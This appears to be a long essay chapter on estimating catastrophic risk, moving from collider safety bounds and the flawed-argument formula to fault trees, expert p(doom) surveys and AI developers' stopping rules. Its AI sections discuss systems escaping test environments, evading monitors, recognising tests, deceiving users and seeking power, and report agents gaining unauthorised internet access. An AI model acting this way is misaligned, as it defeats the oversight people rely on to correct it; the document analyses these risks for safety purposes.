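Half a century later, physicists did publish bounds on the probability of destroying the world. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some members of the public feared it would create something that would consume the planet. Most of the attention went to the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei and convert them into more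 strange matter until nothing else was left.

Brookhaven asked Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review the danger. They argued mainly from theory that strangelets probably do not exist in a stable form, would probably have a positive charge if they did, and would be very hard to make in such hot collisions. They added evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space. These have struck the Moon's bare surface for billions of years without destroying it, sometimes with more energy than RHIC could produce.

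Cosmic rays striking the Moon are an imperfect comparison for a collider. Collider beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would shoot into the Moon at great speed and might break apart before it did harm. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would sometimes end up inside stars and make them explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this happens. The three physicists used this limit to calculate that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was below two in 100 million.

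CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a similar review for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened in 2008. The review estimated how many times cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of all the collisions in the LHC programme. The rule of three from the last section turns such a count into an upper limit on the chance of disaster in one programme.

| Where the collisions happened | Equivalent LHC programmes | 95% upper limit per programme |
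|---|---|---|
| On Earth | About 10⁵ | 3 in 100,000 |
| On the Sun | About 10⁹ | 3 in a billion |
| On all the stars in the visible universe | About 10³¹ | 3 in 10³¹ |

The Earth's survival alone is weak evidence here, because an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the probability of catastrophe would still allow about 200,000 expected deaths. The survival of stars gives a far lower limit, if a dangerous product would affect them as it would affect the Earth. This was in doubt for microscopic black holes, because most of those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while some of those made in a collider might stay in the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes. These stars have survived for so long that any black hole the LHC could make must either decay or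 grow too slowly to matter.

### Kent's objection to the bounds

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that the published bounds for RHIC were not low enough. He multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's bound of two in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill that many people. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review, about one in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

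Kent calculated that, to be consistent with the rules for protecting the public from radiation, a collider's risk of catastrophe should be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ per year, even if one gives no weight to future generations. Over ten years of operation, this limit is about two million times stricter than the bound of two in 100 million.

Kent's criticism is fair, but it applies only to what the cosmic-ray evidence can prove by itself. That evidence gives upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on theory and thought the true risk was far below those limits. Meeting Kent's standard for RHIC therefore requires trusting the theory, so the probability that the theory is wrong matters.

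### Survivors as witnesses

In *Nature* in 2005, Max Tegmark, who promoted the Compton constant twenty years later, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out another weakness in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. If cosmic rays destroyed 999 planets in every 1,000, the inhabitants of the remaining one would look back on billions of years without a disaster. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence than the count in the first row of the table suggests.

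The survival of the Moon and distant stars is better evidence of safety than Earth's survival, because people would still be here to notice if the Moon or a star had been destroyed. Their survival is not evidence against a third scenario, vacuum decay, in which a collision would shift space itself into a more stable state. That change would spread at almost the speed of light and leave no one to observe it.

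Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 4.5 billion years ago. Many similar planets are older. If such disasters were common, planets that formed later would be less likely to survive until observers appeared, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. At a rate of ten disasters per billion years in any given place, a planet that formed a billion years later than another would be about 22,000 times less likely to survive long enough, and observers would be very unlikely to find themselves on one that formed as late as the Earth. From the ages of planets, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 99.9% confidence that such natural disasters strike less than once in a billion years. Collisions in nature vastly outnumber those in colliders, so the risk that a collider adds must be much smaller still.

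The correction shows that a flaw can survive in an argument that many good physicists have read. The earlier reviewers overlooked a point about evidence but made no error in physics, and fixing the flaw did not change the reassuring conclusion.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, put the general problem into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

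P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The sound case adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk and the flawed case adds 10⁻⁶, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. If the physicists refined their calculation until the stated risk was one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

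Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg divide the possible flaws in a risk estimate into flaws in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. They roughly gauge how often flaws occur from the rate at which journals retract papers and from estimates of how many more should be retracted. This suggests that assuming one paper in 1,000 is flawed is not unduly pessimistic. A safety report may get more scrutiny than an ordinary paper, but its authors may also be working on an unfamiliar question against a deadline.

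A flawed argument can overstate or understate the danger, but these errors do not cancel out. If the stated risk is one in a billion, correcting an exaggeration can lower it by at most one in a billion, whereas correcting an oversight can raise it by much more.

The weakest number in the example is the last one, the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding a fatal mistake in LA-602, for example, would not make people fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This number strongly affects the total risk, as the table shows with the stated risk fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

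| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

There is good reason to prefer the upper rows for colliders, because the feared outcomes require several unusual things to be true at once and no accepted theory predicts them. The number was harder to choose for the bomb in 1942, because Teller's mechanism used a real reaction that releases energy. If Bethe's first calculation had one chance in 100 of a serious flaw, and such a flaw left one chance in 1,000 of ignition, the overall chance of ignition would have been ten in a million, and a rule with Compton's supposed limit would have forbidden the test.

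Physicists can also reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by finding a second one. If two arguments each have one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If they also share an assumption that has one chance in 10,000 of being false, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000. The survival of stars is useful evidence for both the Trinity test and colliders because it does not depend on whether physicists in Los Alamos or Geneva used the right equation, although they still need some theory to judge whether the stars are a fair comparison.

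The formula matters for acts that neither people nor nature has tried before. People have boiled kettles so many times that they don't need an argument to show that it is safe. This answers a possible objection to the formula, which is that if every argument has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, it seems nobody could ever show that any act has a risk below one in a million.

### Which of these replies AI developers have

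The bomb physicists' willingness to investigate the worst case transfers to other technologies, but their methods for reaching a conclusion mostly do not. Homeland Security News Wire makes the broader argument that their discipline transfers to any technology.

LA-602 began with a known mechanism and compared two rates. The physicists could exaggerate the danger because they had some idea how large each quantity could be. An AI developer can partly copy this approach by assuming the worst about a system's intentions, as in the oversight games, where the system always tries to escape. The developer then also needs an upper limit on what the system can do, such as how well it can find flaws in software or persuade the people who guard it. Nobody has an equation for that limit, least of all for a superintelligent system.

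Developers can argue that a system is safe because it is not able to escape, monitors would catch it if it tried, and people could shut it down afterwards. These arguments are not independent, because all three could fail if the system is much more capable than its developer believes. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the developer has misjudged it so badly, the chance that all three fail is at least about one in 1,000.

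There is no natural evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's collisions a vast number of times, and at higher energies than the LHC can reach, but nothing in nature has built and run systems more capable than people. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier AI systems, which is short and includes only systems weaker than the next one will be. Relying on it is like judging the LHC's safety from cosmic rays that had only ever struck the Moon with less energy than the collider produces.

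The risk if the safety argument is flawed is also much harder to dismiss for AI than for colliders. Amodei and Christiano, who both know the field well, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more without assuming that anyone has made a mistake in a calculation. If the risk given a flaw is 10%, an argument with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed leaves a risk of at least 0.1%, however low the stated figure. This would satisfy Barnes's ceiling of 1%. A bound of one in a million would require an argument with no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious flaw. The published record does not support that level of reliability even in physics.

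## Risk models and expert estimates

The bomb and collider calculations rested on physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems escape control. A developer that wants the probability of losing control therefore has to calculate it from the probabilities of smaller events, or ask experts for their opinion. In practice it does both, because experts supply most of the smaller probabilities.

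### Building a probability from parts

A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes. In an invented example, operators cannot shut a system down if the remote switch fails and they cannot cut the power by hand. The switch fails if the network is down (1%) or the control software is faulty (2%), and the chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. If the operators fail to cut the power 5% of the time, the chance that both methods fail is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15%.

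An event tree starts with one event and works forward through what might follow. When an agent leaves its test environment, an alarm might sound 90% of the time. Staff might contain the agent in 95% of cases if the alarm sounds and in 20% if it does not. The probability that staff fail to contain the agent is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5%. Almost two thirds of that comes from the 10% of cases without an alarm, so the developer should improve the alarm first.

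Both calculations go wrong if several failures share a cause that the tree leaves out. A Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, can include the shared cause. Each variable in the network has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. For example, the network could include a 10% chance that a system is much more capable than its developer believes.

| | As capable as believed (90%) | Much more capable (10%) |
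|---|---|---|
| Monitors miss an escape attempt | 2% | 50% |
| Shutdown then fails | 5% | 60% |
| Both happen | 0.1% | 30% |

The overall chance of both a miss and a failed shutdown is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. Multiplying the average chance of a miss (6.8%) by the average chance of a failed shutdown (10.5%) would give only 0.7%. The network can also be used to update these probabilities with new evidence. If the monitors miss one staged attempt, the chance that the system is much more capable rises from 10% to 74%, and the chance that a shutdown would fail rises to 45%.

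### Errors in a five-step chain

Many published estimates use a simpler model, a chain of steps that must all happen. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | A third of the best guess | Best guess | Three times the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acquires a goal its developer did not intend | 6.7% | 20% | 60% |
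| It acts on that goal against instructions | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Monitors miss this | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| It gains lasting access to outside computers | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| People cannot regain control | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| All five | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 412 |

If the estimates at all five steps are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. With a limit of one in 10,000, the developer would continue based on its best guesses but stop based on the figures in the last column.

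Errors may partly cancel. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, all five err in the same direction only one time in 16. But three times in eight, the result is still wrong by a factor of at least 27. The average of the possible results is about 13 times the best guess, because tripling a probability adds more than dividing it by three removes. A developer that multiplies its best guesses will therefore tend to understate its risk.

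The errors could realistically all be in the same direction, since one misjudgement of the system's ability would affect nearly every row. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to rise together, yet most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Modelling the connections is laborious, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45.

The way an assessor frames the chain also affects the estimate. Losing control looks unlikely if it requires enough steps, as almost any outcome would. But the assessor could instead list five things that must all go right for people to stay in control. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of staying in control is only 59%. Each list can look reasonable on its own, but they cannot both be right.

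### Reactors and the space shuttle

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. His team applied fault trees and event trees to two American reactors and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that the methods were sound and that regulators should use them more. But because data were scarce and failures with a common cause were hard to estimate, the group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

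Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had ranked the dangers better than it had estimated the total risk. It had not examined that reactor, but it had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most.

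By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and the cores of five large ones had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, there would have been fewer than one in all that time. The comparison is rough because the study covered only two designs, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But Lewis's group thought the study handled common causes badly, and a wave that disables every backup at once is a common cause.

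The physicist Richard Feynman found a much wider disagreement when he helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

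NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. The two losses settled the dispute, but they killed 14 astronauts. Estimates of the probability of permanently losing control of AI can't be tested by waiting for failures, because people could not recover from the first one.

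### Risk models for AI in 2026

Jackson and colleagues' review of AI risk modelling (September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two approaches. In one, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start from concrete scenarios, such as a certain kind of criminal using AI to attack a certain kind of company. They estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Historical data provide a baseline, and experts judge how much a model's score on a relevant test should raise each figure. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

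The other approach, which Jackson proposed with a different team, uses a Bayesian network of attacks and defences to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyberattack threat crosses a stated limit. In its standard form, the network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence. Its tables also grow quickly, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows.

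Both approaches were first developed for people's misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where there are incident records and a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but loss of control has no such catalogue. Even in cybersecurity, the workshop participants thought many methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can justify stopping if it is already too high, but it can never justify continuing, because the total risk could be higher.

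Risk modellers usually validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes. Modellers can vary each input to see how much the result changes, and check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the figures. They can also test single steps, for example with trials of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. A model that passes all these checks may still give an overall estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100.

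Risk models rely on expert judgement where data are missing, but few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is changing it. Workshop participants considered using generalist forecasters with good records instead, though it is unclear whether their skill extends to highly technical questions. They also considered having language models stand in for the experts. This is inexpensive but circular, because a developer would be relying on an AI system's judgement to decide whether AI systems are safe. A more capable system might also have reasons to distort its answers.

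The participants largely agreed that the field should use several models rather than look for one correct model. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in the answer should rise, and if the answers differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Models that give different estimates of the total risk may still show that the same safeguard helps most. This helps developers choose safeguards, but applying a go/no-go rule requires comparing the total risk with a bound.

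### Models of losing control itself

A few researchers have modelled loss of control rather than misuse. An early example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), traced the steps from an AI that improves itself to one that causes a global catastrophe. The best-known calculation is in the philosopher Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked how likely AI systems were to permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and broke the question into six steps.

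| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
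| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

Carlsmith calls these numbers "subjective, unstable". He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the chain, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Small changes at each step could account for most of that increase, since raising each of the first five figures by a seventh takes the product from 5% to 10%.

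Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* estimates the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. This is a fair description of the uncertainty but a poor basis for a decision, because a developer that wants to minimise expected harm has to use the average. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, the risk is very probably tiny, but the average is about 2%.

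EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, modelled the process over time instead. Its model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to reproduce itself in them. Roughly, the uncooperative share of newly produced work is

(1 − f) × (L + k × q)

where q is the present uncooperative share, k is how well such work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, L is the share that other work produces by accident, and f is the fraction that developers detect and fix. With invented values of 5% for q, 1 for k, 5% for L and 30% for f, the new share is 7%, so the problem grows.

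In EleutherAI's central estimate, the uncooperative share of AI work starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. The modellers treat anything above 10% as high risk, though they admit this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. When they drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, 35% of the runs ended well. The remaining 65% is not the probability of losing control, because the model tracks only the uncooperative share, its creators trust it less once that share is large, and different input ranges would have given a different percentage.

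The results are also very sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure well. Halving the accidental production of uncooperative work brings the long-run share below 10%. If only a tenth of today's misbehaviour is of a kind that reproduces itself, the long-run share is near 1.5%. EleutherAI's most useful finding for a go/no-go rule is that, for every run that ended well, there was one that ended badly in which the misbehaviour visible to developers stayed within two percentage points of the good run's. Developers therefore could not take low observed misbehaviour as confirmation of a good path, though high levels could reveal a bad one.

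Researchers can also measure factors that contribute to loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combined tests of motive, capability and evasion into a score that correlated strongly with failure rates in simulations. The score helps to rank models but does not estimate how likely a real loss of control is.

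All such models depend on which outcomes they count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. p₃ is the probability that the AI is badly aligned, and p₄ is the probability that people cannot correct it if it is well aligned. With invented values of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the probability of doom is 8.8% and the probability of a takeover is 20%. The difference is the probability of a takeover by an AI that treats people well and accepts correction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a model limited to sudden catastrophes in effect sets the probability of gradual, permanent disempowerment to zero.

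### What the experts' percentages refer to

Most of the figures the public hears don't come from a model. They became front-page news in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* report several. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, adds others from filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies.

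| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover, if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction |
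| Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |

Yann LeCun gave no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people are not all estimating the same outcome, since the takeover Christiano estimates, for example, could leave everyone alive. The period an estimate covers can also change when it is reported. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", but a summary above the article gives it for "this decade", which had little more than three years left if it ends with 2029. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be 3.4% over that shorter period.

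The interviewees are also not a fair sample. Palisade Research, the organisation behind the interviews, says that it found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Companies may also gain from making their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

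The research group AI Impacts surveyed many more people. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results, which were published in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024. AI Impacts asked them for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question combined, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

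AI Impacts had invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. If the others would have averaged 5%, the mean for the whole group would be about 6%. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Respondents expected even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, but even odds of machines being able to automate every occupation only by 2098, a 56-year gap between events that sound nearly the same. Answers to a question about permanent loss of power may depend just as much on its phrasing.

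### Domain experts and trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records of forecasting short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had them debate extinction risks with specialists. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares the results with Ord's estimate of a 16% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. The superforecasters put that chance at about 1% and the specialists at about 6%. For extinction caused by AI alone, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the specialists' was 3%.

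Specialists know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its dangers. Superforecasters avoid that bias but may rely too heavily on how rarely drastic events happen. A later project brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find out which evidence would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group would have changed its estimates much in response to news about AI's economic effects or its progress in many other skills. The two groups' estimates were closer for longer periods, so they disagreed partly about when a disaster might happen.

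The two groups' forecasting records give only limited help in judging whose risk estimates are better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is some evidence that both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more so. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous a very capable system would be, which is a separate input to a risk estimate.

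Calibration is also hard to check at low probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a probability of one in 10,000, and none of them happens, the record rules out an average rate above about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials. But the record is too short to show whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Forecasters also build their good records on questions that resolve within a few years, which lets them learn from mistakes, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on forecasts about losing control of AI.

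### Whether to state a number at all

Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of comparable cases to consult. Two sceptics of technological doom argue in Breakthrough Journal that people should examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims of catastrophe. That demand is reasonable, and Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities comes closer to meeting it than a figure of 10% given without its reasoning, which does not meet it.

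Critics also worry that listeners will mistake these estimates for measurements. According to Axios, people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. But a passenger who hears that a new aircraft has a 10% chance of disaster assumes that someone has measured the risk. If the speaker means only "quite possible, and I don't know", nobody should use the figure in calculations or compare it with someone else's 5%.

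The main argument for stating numbers is that decisions imply them anyway. A developer that considers wrongly continuing 1,000 times as bad as wrongly stopping, and continues, is acting as if the probability of losing control were below about 0.1%. Refusing to state a figure does not avoid that judgement, and makes it harder to question. However, the decision implies only an upper limit on the probability, and only if the developer weighs expected losses.

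Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps. Their individual figures and reviews are public, as he describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, so a reader can see where any of them disagrees with him.

Comparisons over time are less reliable than they look, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this may not reflect a sharp rise in concern. In the combined results, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If slightly fewer had, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps as low as 5%.

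### Decisions with a range of 1% to 50%

A wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision if the whole range lies on one side of the bound. If the bound is 0.1%, a developer that accepts any figure between 1% and 50% should stop, and more precise research would not change that. Under some of the economists' and Bostrom's limits, which run from about 2% to over 90%, the same range could leave the decision open or favour going ahead. Some decisions need even less precision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make the problem a national security priority. Many researchers have also reached a view on the pace of AI development without agreeing on a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more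 than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

The range leaves out some informed people who would put the risk far below 1%, so sceptics will say it begs the question. Including them lowers the estimate less than one might expect because, as with a safety argument that may be flawed, a 1% chance that the people who say 10% are right contributes 0.1% by itself. To stay below a bound of 0.1%, a developer would have to be almost certain that the 10% estimate is wrong, and the published evidence doesn't justify that certainty.

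A more serious difficulty is that the experts' figures cover all AI development over years or decades, while the developer is deciding about one training run. The table converts total risk into risk per step, first assuming the risk is spread evenly over 100 steps, then assuming it all falls on five of them.

| Total risk | Each of 100 equally risky steps | Each of five risky steps |
|---|---|---|
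| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 13% |

If the risk is spread evenly across the steps, a bound of 0.1% per step falls in the middle of the range of expert estimates, so the developer cannot use those estimates to decide whether to continue. If all the risk falls on five steps, every estimate in the range puts those five above the bound, and the other 95 are safe. The developer then needs to know whether its next system is one of the five, and none of the surveys included that question.

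## What developers and regulators require instead of a probability

Developers make decisions about a next system several times a year, but no survey asks whether that system is one of the dangerous ones. The rules for these decisions hardly ever mention a probability of losing control. In most cases the developer also wrote the rules, runs the tests and judges the results. Developers' past behavior under these rules is therefore evidence about premise 5, that whoever calculates the probability will report it truthfully and stop when it is too high.

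### What made OpenAI stop, and what let it continue

Between July and September 2026 OpenAI paused some part of its work four times and cancelled a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describe the summer's pauses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September pause, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the cancelled release. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training that rewards a system for good results.

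| What OpenAI stopped | Why | What let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | The model failed in ways that existing tests did not cover | New tests, closer monitoring and more control for users |
| Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | A separate check of each kind of run under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks in August | The break-in, and early signs that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability | Stronger barriers around research systems and wider monitoring |
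| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September | An agent in training gained limited internet access | Tighter security |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It deceived users more than its predecessor did, and went ahead without permission | Nothing yet, though OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August. When it announced the hold, it set no threshold for this evidence, so outsiders had no standard for checking the decision to restart.

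None of the conditions in the table is a probability. The numbers in OpenAI's rules mostly concern speed. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small go/no-go rule that rightly treats doubt as a reason to stop. OpenAI has also built a control that halts a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家. A fast stop limits the damage only from attempts that people notice.

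These decisions are evidence for premise 5, because OpenAI gave up time and money and told the public. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. The cancelled release is the clearest case of a company acting on test results, but cancelling was also in OpenAI's commercial interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder for a company to stop a profitable system that customers like and that fails only a test for loss of control.

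### From risk scores to safety cases

OpenAI's first framework came close to setting a risk threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), staff would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the score was medium or below, and would stop developing one if it could not get the risk below critical. The chief executive made the decisions, and the board could overrule him.

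OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four scores with two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group judges whether they do and makes a recommendation, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk does not rise.

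OpenAI's 2025 thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI set no thresholds for a model's ability to copy itself, act alone for long periods or undermine safeguards, which are some of the most direct routes to losing control. It put these abilities in a separate research category, for which it was still developing tests.

In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* in September 2026, Altman conceded another gap, that the older frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models. He says OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

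OpenAI published guidelines for these cases at the end of that month, under the title "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents:

- reviewers check the training data for tasks that reward cheating;
- automated graders do not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there;
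- the developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter;
- a live monitor can pause a run automatically;
- the developer tracks how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and sets levels that block further progress.

The last item is relevant to premise 3. If a developer could reliably measure how often a model recognises its tests, and blocked any model that recognised more than 10% of them, it would lose at most a tenth of its evidence to recognised trials.

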